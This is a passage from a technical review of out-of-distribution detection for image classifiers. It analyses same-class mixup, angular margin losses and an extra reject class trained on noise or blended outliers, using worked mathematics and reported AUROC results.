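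The other way to obtain the OOD term is to estimate it from OOD examples. Given OOD inputs $z_1, \dots, z_m$, a learner can estimate $R_{\text{out}}$ by the average of $\ell(h(z_j), k+1)$, just as ERM estimates $R_{\text{in}}$, and can also blur or mix those inputs. The estimate is valid for the distribution that the $z_j$ came from, and applying it to other distributions is extrapolation. Outlier exposure trains on a similar term, with a uniform target in place of the extra label. Ravikumar and colleagues combined a vicinity for the known classes with an extra class trained on noise, so their method both changes the estimate of the ID term and adds an OOD term. If it detects OOD inputs better than ERM, the improvement could come from either change.

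## Mixing examples of the same class

Ravikumar and colleagues define the vicinity of the known classes with a restricted form of mixup. It blends each training image only with other images of its own class, so it never produces a mixed label. This blending uses no OOD examples, so it can help a detector only by changing how the network behaves near the ID data.

### The procedure

For each image in a training batch:

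1. Take the image $x$ and its class $c$.
2. Draw another training image $x'$ of class $c$.
3. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
4. Average the two images pixel by pixel: $\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x'$.
5. Train the network on $\tilde{x}$ with the label $c$.

Two photographs of dogs give a double exposure with the label "dog". As a vicinal distribution around training example $i$, this is

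$$\nu(x, y \mid x_i, y_i) = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j:\, y_j = y_i} \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[\delta_{\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j}(x)\big]\, \delta_{y_i}(y)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of training images in the class of example $i$. Ravikumar and colleagues do not state the distribution of $\lambda$. The examples below take it as uniform, the setting that Zhang and colleagues used for ordinary mixup on CIFAR.

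Ordinary mixup already mixes some examples of the same class, because one random pair in ten shares a class on CIFAR-10 and one in a hundred on CIFAR-100.

The method of choosing the partner $x'$ affects how many images are mixed with a different image. When Zhang and colleagues tried same-class mixing on CIFAR-10, they shuffled the images of each class within a batch and mixed each image with the one that took its place. In a batch of 128 images from ten classes, about 8% of the images stay in place, so they mix with themselves and do not change. With 100 classes, about 57% would stay in place, because a typical batch holds only one or two images of each class. Drawing partners from all the training images of the class avoids this problem.

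### The close-boundary hypothesis

Ravikumar and colleagues expected vicinal training to produce "a more close-fitting decision boundary" around the ID data. Their argument has three premises:

- Virtual examples widen the support of the training distribution.
- A network trained on this wider support draws its decision boundary closer to the ID data.
- With a closer boundary, fewer OOD inputs receive high confidence.

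They do not derive any of these, and their experiments test only whether detectors improve. They also appeal to VRM's ability to interpolate smoothly between classes, but that is a property of cross-class mixup, where the label changes gradually from one class to another. Under same-class mixing, every virtual example has the full label of one class, so no example trains the network's behaviour between classes.

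### Mixtures fill the inside of a class

The claim about support is literally true. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and under ERM these are isolated points. Same-class mixing joins every pair with a line segment, which makes about 12.5 million segments per class.

All of these segments lie inside the convex hull of the class, the smallest region that contains its training images and every weighted average of them. If a class has training points at 1, 2 and 4 on a line, its mixtures fill in the range between 1 and 4, and no choice of $\lambda$ produces a 5. Gaussian noise extends the class beyond this range, since half of the noisy copies of the point at 4 land above 4.

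Mixing also pulls the training data towards the class mean. Let $x$ and $x'$ be independent draws from a class with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. Then

$$\tilde{x} - \mu = \lambda(x - \mu) + (1-\lambda)(x' - \mu)$$

The two deviations are independent, so the cross term is zero on average and the variance of the mixture for a given $\lambda$ is $\big(\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\big)v$. When $\lambda$ is uniform, $\lambda^2$ and $(1-\lambda)^2$ each average one third, so the mixtures have 2/3 of the original variance. For a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ weight, the fraction is $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$, which falls toward one half as $\alpha$ grows and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches 0, where mixing stops. Gaussian noise instead increases the variance, by $\sigma^2$ in every direction.

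In many dimensions, this shrinkage can move the mixtures entirely away from the real data. In an idealised class whose 3,072 pixel values are independent Gaussians with unit variance, the squared deviations of an example add up to about 3,072, so its distance from the mean is nearly always within two or three units of 55.4. The midpoint of two examples is only about 39.2 from the mean, so midpoints and real examples almost never lie at the same distance. The separation is less complete for real photographs, because their pixels depend heavily on one another, but the loss of a third of the variance does not depend on the class's distribution.

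A network trained on mixtures is tested on real images whose squared distance from the class mean is, on average, 1.5 times that of the training mixtures. For ordinary mixup, Carratino and colleagues could correct for this mismatch by shrinking the test inputs towards the dataset mean. Here the same correction would shrink each input towards the mean of its own class, but the class is unknown at test time.

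In CIFAR-100, the convex hull of a class's 500 training images has at most 499 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional pixel space, so almost every new image of the class falls outside it. A boundary drawn tightly around the hull would reject nearly all the test images it was supposed to accept. Since the mixtures cover so little of the class, whether mixing helps must depend on how the network generalises from them.

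### Mixing does not draw the boundary closer

A linear classifier with the largest possible margin gives the clearest counterexample. Let the classifier score inputs by $w^\top x + b$, and let every positive training example score at least 1. A mixture of two positives then scores

$$w^\top \tilde{x} + b = \lambda\,(w^\top x + b) + (1-\lambda)(w^\top x' + b) \;\ge\; 1$$

In the same way, mixtures of negatives score at most $-1$ if the negatives do. A hard-margin SVM finds the smallest $w$ that satisfies all these conditions. The conditions on the real examples already imply those on the mixtures, so adding the mixtures doesn't change the boundary. For example, with negatives at $-4$ and $-1$ and positives at 3 and 5, the boundary is at 1. Adding mixtures between $-4$ and $-1$ and between 3 and 5 leaves it there, because mixing within a class never creates a point closer to the other class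 than the closest real example.

If the loss also penalises the spread within a class, mixing does change the answer, but in an unhelpful direction. For a linear function with squared loss and uniform $\lambda$, the variance result above gives

$$R_{\text{same}}(w) = R_{\text{emp}}(w) - \tfrac{1}{3}\, w^\top \Sigma_{\text{w}}\, w$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{w}}$ is the average covariance within a class. Gaussian noise added a penalty on large weights. Same-class mixing subtracts one. Suppose positive inputs have mean 1 and variance 0.25, negative inputs have mean $-1$ and the same variance, and the labels are 1 and $-1$. Then ERM minimises $(1-w)^2 + 0.25w^2$ and chooses a slope of 0.8. With mixing, the variance falls to 1/6 and the best slope rises to 0.857. The output for a distant input at $x = 10$ rises from 8 to 8.57, so the function becomes more extreme far from the data.

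Similarly, for a linear model with any convex loss, including cross-entropy, the loss on a mixture of two same-class examples never exceeds the weighted average of their losses, so the mixtures are on average no harder than the real data. The generalisation bound that Zhang, Hsieh and Tao proved for VRM favours vicinities whose virtual examples are harder than real ones, a condition that same-class mixing cannot meet in a linear model.

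Ravikumar and colleagues' expectation has some basis for neural networks, which are not linear in the pixels. A flexible network trained by ERM may leave a pocket between two dog photographs where it predicts "cat". No training image lies in the pocket, so ERM does not penalise the error. Same-class mixing puts examples labelled "dog" there and tends to close the pocket, which fits their remark that mixing within a class should produce more convex decision boundaries. But closing a pocket enlarges the region assigned to dogs, because the boundary inside the convex hull of the dog photographs moves away from them or disappears.

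Whether that is desirable depends on what the pocket contains. Imagine a class whose examples all lie on a circle of radius 1, with nothing inside it. Mixtures of random pairs fall on chords of the circle, and with uniform $\lambda$ the share of them within distance $r$ of the centre is

$$P\big(\|\tilde{x}\| < r\big) = 1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

At $r = 0.5$ this is 13.4%, so more than one in eight virtual examples lie within 0.5 of the centre, where no real example occurs, and all of them have the label of the class. A network that fits the mixtures will assign the centre to the class with high confidence, so MSP will accept an OOD input that falls there. A detector that accepts only inputs within 0.5 of a training example would reject it, because the centre is at distance 1 from every training example.

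If the hole contains another known class, the labels conflict, as in Chidambaram and colleagues' three-point example. In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) calculated how much mixup reduces the margin in the same arrangement, using a classifier with one adjustable parameter fitted by squared error. Under ordinary mixup with uniform $\lambda$, the margin was 7/16. When they mixed only examples of different classes, which excludes the pairs that same-class mixup keeps, the margin was 1/2, the largest possible.

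Their experiments on synthetic data include a shape close to the ring, a standard dataset in which one circle lies inside another. Ordinary mixup lowered accuracy there by 13.9 percentage points compared with standard training, though the difference varied widely between runs. On a two-circle dataset of their own design, it lowered accuracy by 33.6 points. Ordinary mixup also blends examples from different classes, so these figures do not isolate the effect of same-class pairs, but they show that filling in a class can reduce accuracy when the classes have holes. It is hard to say how often classes of photographs have such holes in pixel space, but real photographs are rarely double exposures, so the segments probably run through a lot of empty space.

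### A closer boundary need not lower confidence

Suppose mixing did move a boundary. In a classifier without an extra class, every boundary separates two known classes, so moving it towards one moves it away from the other. Take a two-class model whose confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-d})$ at distance $d$ from the boundary, with one class around $-1$ and the other around 3. Moving the boundary from 1 to 2 brings it closer to the class at 3. An OOD input at 0 is then two units from the boundary instead of one, and the model's confidence that it belongs to the class at $-1$ rises from 0.73 to 0.88. For an OOD input at 10, the confidence drops from 0.9999 to 0.9997, a change that no threshold could make use of.

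To fit closely around the ID data as a whole, a boundary needs training examples on its far side, and same-class mixing supplies none. Every virtual example lies in the hull of a known class and rewards confidence in that class. Two networks that agree on all the hulls therefore have exactly the same vicinal risk, even if one is 99.9% confident on every input outside them and the other spreads its probability evenly there. The architecture and the optimiser determine which of these networks results from training. For ReLU networks, the theorem by Hein and colleagues applies whatever the training data were, so confidence still tends to 1 along almost every line out of the origin.

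The claim about confidence is more plausible if the network has an output class for out-of-distribution inputs, because it then trains on examples from both sides of a boundary around the in-distribution data. Ravikumar and colleagues included such a class, trained on Gaussian noise, in the networks they called VRM. The position of that boundary depends as much on the noise as on the mixtures.

### The earlier accuracy experiment

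Zhang and colleagues said that same-class mixing did not bring the gains of mixup, and they supported this with an ablation study, which changes one component of a method at a time. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Mixup works better with the smaller value and ERM with the larger. The table gives some of their test errors as percentages, each the median over the last ten epochs.

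| Training method | Label of the mixture | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Mixup, random pairs from all classes | Mixed | 4.24 | 4.68 |
| Random pairs from all classes | That of the closer image | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Random pairs from the same class | Unchanged | 5.23 | 5.55 |
| Near neighbours from the same class | Unchanged | 5.45 | 5.52 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.05$ | Unchanged | 5.53 | 5.04 |
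| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.2$ | Unchanged | 7.16 | 7.24 |

Mixing random pairs of same-class examples gives an error 0.30 points lower than ERM at the smaller weight decay and 0.37 points higher at the larger. Each method has an error of about 5.2% at its better weight decay. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an error rate near 5% is about 0.2 points, so there is no sign of a real difference in accuracy.

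The two rows for random pairs from all classes explain much of this. Both use the same kind of mixed images, but replacing the mixed label with the label of the closer image raises the error from 4.24% to 5.17%. Most of mixup's advantage over ERM in that column therefore depends on the mixed labels, which same-class mixing lacks. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability to the wrong classes, does not fully replace them. When Zhang and colleagues combined it with mixing images from all classes, the lowest error was 4.98%.

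Mixing near neighbours, here the 200 closest images of the same class, comes from SMOTE, a 2002 method that creates extra examples of rare classes. Mixing neighbours would largely avoid the problem with the ring, since two points 20 degrees apart on the circle have a midpoint at 98.5% of the radius. On CIFAR-10, however, it was no more accurate than mixing random pairs.

None of these figures measures detection. The detectors use the distribution of confidence and features, which a training method can change without changing accuracy.

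### What mixing could do to the features

To keep its loss low on the mixtures, a network has to keep the logit of class $c$ highest along the whole segment from $x$ to $x'$, which is easiest if its output changes slowly there. Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence of such smoothing for ordinary mixup. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with mixup and one without, at points between random pairs of training images. The mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image, and its gradients with respect to the input were smaller.

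If same-class mixing has a similar effect in the layer before the logits, it may move the features of each class closer together. The Mahalanobis detector would then estimate a smaller covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and assign a larger distance to an OOD input whose features had not moved. This is the most plausible way for same-class mixing to help a detector, and it does not require a closer decision boundary.

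The same smoothing could hurt ODIN, which relies on ID images having larger gradients than OOD images. Training the output to stay constant between images of a class reduces gradients in the directions where ID data vary. This may be one reason ODIN did worse with VRM on CIFAR-100 in Ravikumar and colleagues' experiments, though their method also included the noise class.

However, the loss does not force the features to become compact. Cross-entropy is low once the right logit is well above the others, even if the class's features remain widely scattered. In *CASE*, Feng, Jin and Wang similarly argue that softmax cross-entropy is adequate for classifying ID samples but not well designed for OOD detection. They propose a method that makes each class compact and separates it from the others.

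### Adding an angular margin

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, who worked on the boundary in 2020, turned to the features in *Intra-Class Mixup for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). They say that ERM and cross-class mixup both leave a large angular spread in the features, and they add an angular margin to same-class mixing.

The angles come from the last layer of the network. Ignoring the constant term, the logit of class $j$ is the product of a weight vector $w_j$ and the feature vector $z$. If all weight vectors have length 1, this equals

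$$f_j = w_j^\top z = \|z\| \cos\theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $j$. The network predicts the class with the smallest angle. Each class therefore occupies a cone of directions around its weight vector, and angular spread measures how wide that cone is. An OOD input whose features point into the cone looks like a member of the class.

Ordinary cross-entropy allows the feature vectors of each class to spread over a wide cone. If two classes have weight vectors at a right angle, a feature vector between them is on the correct side when it is within 45 degrees of its own class's weight vector. Cross-class mixup further encourages the network to use the space between the cones, because the loss on an image that is 70% dog and 30% truck is lowest when the logits favour dog only slightly. The network can produce such logits with a feature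 vector that points between the two weight vectors, or with a shorter one.

Mixing examples of the same class does not by itself narrow a cone of feature vectors. The vectors within, say, 40 degrees of a given direction form a convex set, so every weighted average of two feature vectors in the cone is also in the cone. Mixing features would therefore add no new restriction, for the same reason that it did not change the maximum-margin boundary. Mixing pixels can have a different effect because the layers between the pixels and the features are nonlinear, but it is not guaranteed to narrow the cone either.

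An angular margin demands one directly. It makes the training task harder by treating each example as if its angle to the right class were larger than it is. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) gives the loss for SphereFace, a version that multiplies the angle by a number $m$. For one example of class $y$, it is equivalent to

$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{\|z\|\,(\cos\theta_j - \cos m\theta_y)}\Big)$$

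With $m = 1$ this is the ordinary cross-entropy. If the two weight vectors are again at a right angle and the features lie between them, then with $m = 2$ an example counts as correct only if $2\theta < 90° - \theta$, so it has to be within 30 degrees of its own weight vector. ArcFace, a related loss, adds a fixed margin to the angle instead of multiplying it, and a margin of 30 degrees gives the same limit. Both losses leave a 30-degree gap in the middle where neither class meets its condition.

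An angular margin can greatly increase the loss on a single example. If a feature vector has length 10 and lies 40 degrees from its own class's weight vector and 50 degrees from the other's, its logits are 7.66 and 6.43. Ordinary softmax then gives the right class a probability of 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. With an added margin of 30 degrees, the first logit becomes $10\cos 70°$, or 3.42. The probability falls to 0.05 and the loss rises to 3.06, although the example is still closer to its own class. This higher loss strongly pushes the features towards their class's weight vector during training. At an angle of 10 degrees, the loss with the margin is only 0.003.

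Same-class mixtures suit this loss because each has a single correct class to which the margin can apply. When a mixture combines two classes, it is not obvious which class's angle the loss should enlarge.

*Why do Angular Margin Losses work well for Semi-Supervised Anomalous Sound Detection?* (2023), a study of detecting faulty machines by their sound, proves that minimising an angular margin loss also minimises losses that measure the spread of each class. In its experiment, the angular margin loss and the average spread both fell during training, with and without mixup. The classes did not move apart, because the experimenters had fixed their centres at random in 256 dimensions, where random directions are almost at right angles. Because the margin alone can tighten the classes, measuring what same-class mixing adds to a detector that uses both requires a comparison with a network that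 has the margin but no mixing.

Tighter classes leave more of the feature space empty, but this helps detection only if unfamiliar inputs fall in the empty part. *Noisy-ArcMix* (2023), also on machine sounds, reports that combining ArcFace with mixup pulled the features of mixed sounds towards the centre of their class. This made the network more robust to new normal sounds close to the training data, but it could also pull in abnormal sounds, so that their features overlapped with those of normal sounds. Image detectors face the same risk whenever the layers that draw a class's photographs together also act on similar photographs from outside the class. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, an unfamiliar animal is more likely than a house number to fall inside one of the tightened classes.

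## An extra class trained on noise

Same-class mixing gives the network no examples from outside the known classes, so Ravikumar and colleagues added one output for OOD inputs and trained it on random noise, either alone or blended with real outliers.

### How the extra output works

A classifier for $k$ classes receives one more logit, $f_{k+1}$, and the softmax runs over all $k+1$ of them:

$$p_{k+1} = \frac{e^{f_{k+1}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k+1} e^{f_j}}$$

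The detector rejects an input when $p_{k+1}$ exceeds a threshold. An ordinary classifier with logits of 5, 1 and 0 must assign its first class a probability of 97.6%. Adding an extra class with a logit of 7 reduces this to 12% and gives the extra class 88%. If the extra logit is $-2$ instead, the first class keeps 97.5%. The score requires one additional output per input, whereas ODIN and the full Mahalanobis method need a backward pass.

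Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, with the label $k+1$ on every outlier.

The idea is older than the 2020 paper. According to *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019), background classes are most common in object detection, where a network must handle ambiguous image regions as well as objects. It also notes that for a dataset with 1,000 or more classes, it is very hard to find background images that contain none of them. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists reliance on natural outliers as a limitation of outlier exposure. Noise avoids the problem because it is easy to generate and contains none of the dataset's classes.

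A class for "everything else" can also be awkward to train. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) describes networks that each learn some of a dataset's classes and reject the others. The reject class had far more images than any known class, so the experimenters used only a fraction of them and corrected for this by adding a constant to the extra logit. If they kept one image in ten, for example, the constant would be $\ln 10$, or 2.3. The constant doesn't change how $p_{k+1}$ ranks inputs, so the AUROC stays the same, but it changes how many ID images the network assigns to the reject class. The experimenters also found the reject class hard to fit because its images varied so much. Gaussian noise has the opposite problem, because the images are statistically so similar that a network can learn the class too easily.

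### Pure noise and blended outliers

Ravikumar and colleagues used two different versions of the extra class, and evidence for one does not carry over to the other.

The paper compared existing detectors under ERM and VRM, and the extra class in the VRM networks contained pure Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the ID dataset. MSP, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN still computed their own scores, so the noise class could affect them only through the network's weights and outputs. The paper does not specify whether the maximum in MSP includes the extra output. If it does, MSP accepts a noise image with 99% probability in class $k+1$ because it treats the high probability as a very confident prediction.

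For their own detector, they trained the extra class on real images from other datasets and thresholded $p_{k+1}$. The images came from SVHN and TinyImageNet for CIFAR networks, and from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet for SVHN networks. They mixed these outliers with one another and with Gaussian noise, and labelled every blend $k+1$. This is outlier exposure with a different label and added mixing.

Mixing the outliers with one another keeps the network from identifying them by their sharpness. Same-class mixing makes the known-class images look like double exposures, so a network trained with unmixed outliers could learn to treat sharp images as outliers. It would then tend to reject sharp ID photographs at test time.

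### Class $k+1$ or a uniform label

Outlier exposure gives outliers a uniform label over the $k$ known classes instead of adding an extra output. Researchers have disagreed about whether uniform labels work better than an extra class. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure also improves classifiers with a reject class, but that these classifiers were still less competitive than those with the usual outputs. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* also reports better performance with uniform labels.

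Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) recommended the opposite in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They concluded that training with uniform labels still leaves the classifier arbitrarily confident on OOD inputs far from the ID data, and suggested an explicit reject class instead. This fits the theorem by Hein and colleagues that a ReLU network becomes confident in some class as inputs move outward along almost any line. With an extra output, that class can be $k+1$, but it isn't guaranteed to be. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) trained an extra class on a large, uncurated set of outliers and found it effective enough to propose as a standard baseline.

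Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out how the two labels are related. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a training input at $x$ is ID rather than an outlier, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability of class $y$ if it is ID. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output equals the average label at $x$. With an extra class, the ideal outputs are therefore

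$$p_y = q(x)\, p(y \mid x) \quad \text{for the known classes}, \qquad p_{k+1} = 1 - q(x)$$

With uniform labels, each outlier contributes $1/k$ to every known class, so the ideal output is

$$p_y = q(x)\, p(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{k}$$

Dividing the extra class's probability equally among the known classes gives exactly the uniform-label output. The methods are equivalent in this sense, but the conversion cannot be reversed, because the uniform-label output does not show how much of the probability came from the extra class.

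The detection score matters as well. A network with an extra class offers two natural ones, $1 - p_{k+1}$ and the highest probability among the known classes. Suppose there are ten classes. Image A is unmistakably a truck if it is ID at all, but has an even chance of being an outlier. Image B is ID with probability 0.9, and could be a cat (58%) or a dog (42%). Ideal networks give these scores:

| | $1 - p_{k+1}$ | Highest known-class probability | MSP after uniform-label training |
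|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Image B | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Both scores from the extra-class network rank B as more in-distribution than A, though the second does so only slightly. MSP after uniform-label training ranks A higher because it gives more weight to how clearly the image belongs to one class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the uniform label fails completely. A network must identify which country issued a one-euro coin. Each coin has a national side and a side common to all countries. The training outliers are poker chips. A photograph of the common side fits every country equally well, so the ideal output is uniform, as it is for a poker chip. With an extra class, the network can put the poker chip in class $k+1$ and divide the coin's probability among the countries.

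In practice such differences were mostly small. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the same architecture, a wide residual network, in each way. The outliers were from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, which they shrank to 32×32 pixels. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs (×100) were:

| Training outliers | Score | SVHN | Uniform noise | CIFAR-100 | Mean over seven test sets |
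|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MSP | 93.5 | 97.0 | 89.6 | 91.9 |
| OpenImages, uniform label | MSP | 98.5 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 97.3 |
| OpenImages, extra class | $1 - p_{k+1}$ | 99.5 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 95.0 |
| OpenImages, extra class | Highest known-class probability | 98.9 | 100.0 | 90.5 | 97.2 |

Averaged over five combinations of ID dataset and training outliers, the false positive rate at 95% true positives was 19.5% for the uniform label and 19.3% for $1 - p_{k+1}$, compared with 60.8% for a plain classifier. The choice of label therefore matters much less than having good outliers.

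The main weakness of $1 - p_{k+1}$, which is equivalent to Ravikumar and colleagues' score, shows in the CIFAR-100 column. On this near-OOD dataset, it does ten points worse than a plain classifier trained without outliers. It measures only how much an input resembles the training outliers, and CIFAR-100 photographs evidently resemble CIFAR-10 more than they resemble shrunken OpenImages photographs. The same score reached 94.8 on CIFAR-100 when the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which both CIFAR datasets were drawn. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the highest known-class probability as the safest choice when the OOD data are unknown, because it also uses the classifier's confidence.

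### What noise can teach

In principle, adding a noise class can teach a network to recognise inputs far from the training data, which the known classes alone cannot do. The earlier classifier, trained on two points at $-1$ and 1 with Gaussian clouds of $\sigma = 1$, was almost certain of its answer at $x = 10$, where there was no training data. Suppose we add a noise class with the same mean and variance as the blurred data, 0 and 2, and make half the training inputs noise. The ideal network then gives the noise class a probability of 0.49 at $x = 1$ and more than 0.999999 at $x = 10$, so the distant input correctly gets the worse score.

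For noise that is uniform over all possible images, Bitterwolf and colleagues prove more generally that the ideal noise class ranks inputs in exactly the same order as the density of the ID data. But density has performed poorly as an OOD score for images. When they used PixelCNN++, a generative model, to estimate density, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 7.1%. This means that in about 93% of pairs of a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number, the model gave the house number a higher density.

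A real network need not learn anything so elaborate. Liang and colleagues describe the usual construction of noise images, in which every colour value of every pixel is an independent random draw. Photographs are much smoother. If two neighbouring pixels have variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-b)^2\big] = 2v(1-\rho)$$

If neighbouring pixels in a photograph have a correlation of 0.95, their mean squared difference is $0.1v$, where $v$ is the pixel variance. In noise the correlation is 0 and the difference is $2v$, twenty times as large. A 32×32 image has 992 horizontal pairs of neighbours in each colour channel, and the average over that many pairs of Gaussian noise is rarely more than $0.3v$ away from $2v$. A cut-off at $v$ would identify practically all noise images, while a photograph would exceed it only if its mean squared difference were ten times the average.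 A first-layer filter with weights of 1 and $-1$ computes these differences, so the network can bring the loss on the noise class close to zero without learning anything about dogs or trucks. Unfamiliar photographs are smooth too, so this test does not detect them.

Even an ideal network trained with matched Gaussian noise as an extra class can accept images far from its training data. Suppose images have only two pixels, with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and the noise has the same mean and variance but no correlation. If half the training images are noise, the ideal probability of the noise class is 0.16 at $(1, 1)$ and almost exactly 1 at $(1, -1)$. At $(4, 4)$, far outside the training data, it is only 0.0001. Real images are rare there, but noise images are even rarer, so the detector accepts $(4, 4)$ more readily than an ordinary training image. Training on this noise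 therefore helps the detector reject rough images, but not smooth images with extreme pixel values.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network only to distinguish CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. Its training and validation losses fell almost to zero within a few epochs. Its AUROC was 100 on uniform noise, 71.2 on SVHN, 47.3 on CIFAR-100 and 34.7 on LSUN. The average over the seven test sets other than uniform noise was 45.9, slightly below chance. They attribute the differences between datasets to random fluctuation, since noise images are too unlike real photographs to constrain the network's output on them. This network was not trained to classify the known classes, a task that would also shape the features of a joint network, so we cannot infer from this experiment how well MSP or Mahalanobis distance would work on a network with a noise class.

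Hendrycks and colleagues tried outlier exposure using ID images with added Gaussian noise as the outliers. The classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. The smoothness calculation suggests why: even if the noise has only a tenth of the image's variance, it triples the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels, from $0.1v$ to $0.3v$. They gave the outliers a uniform label, but labelling them $k+1$ instead would not remove this cue.

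Image resizing can also create such cues. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if the outliers were resized by a different method from the ID images, a network can separate the two training sets perfectly but fail to generalise to any other OOD data.

### Noise mixed into real outliers

This evidence may not apply to Ravikumar and colleagues' detector, which learns from noise blended into real photographs rather than from noise alone. These blends should be harder and more varied negatives than either noise or photographs by themselves.

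The smoothness example partly supports this. Blend a real outlier with weight $\lambda$ and Gaussian noise of the same variance with weight $1-\lambda$. The mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels becomes

$$\big(0.1\lambda^2 + 2(1-\lambda)^2\big)\, v$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ this is $0.525v$, still about five times the value for a photograph. At $\lambda = 0.9$ it is $0.101v$, almost the same as for a photograph, because blending lowers the contrast of the outlier by about as much as the noise raises the roughness. The network must then rely on some other feature, so such blends are harder negatives than pure noise.

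Blending real outliers with noise does not generally make them harder to recognise, because real outliers are already as smooth as photographs. If $\lambda$ is again uniform between 0 and 1, 73% of the blends are at least twice as rough as a photograph, which makes them easier to recognise. The better reason to add noise is that it makes the outliers more varied.

An experiment with too little variety in its outliers shows why training on noise might help. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained an extra class on SVHN alone, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The network recognised SVHN perfectly, but the AUROC of $1 - p_{k+1}$ on uniform noise was 58.3, compared with 87.7 for MSP on a plain classifier. Training with only house numbers as outliers does not teach a network to put noise in the same class. Averaged over the seven unseen test sets, $1 - p_{k+1}$ scored 83.6, the plain classifier 85.2, and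 the highest known-class probability on the extra-class network 89.6. Hendrycks and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. When they gave difficult outliers more weight in training, detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on noise.

Ravikumar and colleagues tested the effect of noise on their detector directly, using an 18-layer ResNet and the same mixing of outliers in every case. The AUROCs were:

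| Trained on | OOD data | No noise | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.89 | – | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.66 | – | 0.72 |

The training outliers came from SVHN and TinyImageNet, so the first two rows measure how well the detector recognises datasets it has seen. Gaussian noise raises the score by 0.01 on SVHN and doesn't change it on TinyImageNet, while uniform noise lowers both scores. The values are also hard to reconcile with the paper's final benchmark, where a detector of the same design scores 0.999 on both datasets. Ravikumar and colleagues do not explain the difference.

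The LSUN rows are better evidence, because the detector never saw LSUN in training. Gains of 0.03 and 0.06 are well above the sampling error of roughly 0.002 to 0.004 for an AUROC computed from 10,000 images of each kind. But retraining a network from a different random start can change its AUROC by more than this sampling error, and Ravikumar and colleagues don't report repeated runs or a spread. On CIFAR-100, even 0.72 is below the 0.758 that Lee and colleagues measured for MSP on an ordinary, larger network.

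Ravikumar and colleagues do not explain why Gaussian noise should work better than uniform noise. Their experiment has no condition in which the extra class contains only noise, so it supports adding Gaussian noise to real outliers but does not show whether the pure noise class in their comparison of ERM and VRM helped the detectors tested there.

The gain on LSUN does not contradict Hendrycks and colleagues' failure with noise. They made outliers by adding noise to ID images, so only the noise distinguished the outliers from ID images. In Ravikumar and colleagues' blends, the photograph is OOD, and a network can learn from its content when the noise is faint.

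### Other ways to make outliers harder or more varied

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect of outlier variety without using noise. They exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from CIFAR-100 and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which takes into account how rare OOD inputs are. The area was 78.5% with ten outlier classes and 85.1% with thirty, and barely rose with more classes. When they instead gave a CIFAR-100 classifier outliers from CIFAR-10, detection hardly improved, because the dataset's 50,000 images cover a narrow range of subjects. Variety may also be a reason to split the extra class. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a skin-disease classifier that has a separate output for each disease among its training outliers and adds up their probabilities. It detected unseen diseases much better than a version with a single outlier class.

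Several studies have made outliers harder by bringing their content closer to the ID data. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) generated images that resemble the ID data in both meaning and appearance. As training outliers, they worked better than CIFAR-100, which worked better than SVHN, and all three were better than no outliers. Some of the generated images showed no real object, so an outlier need not be realistic in that sense. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, erased the features that identify the class in an ID image and filled the gap with the image's own background, so that a dog on a lawn becomes just a lawn. The network can't use smoothness or the background to recognise such an outlier, so it has to rely on whether the dog is there.

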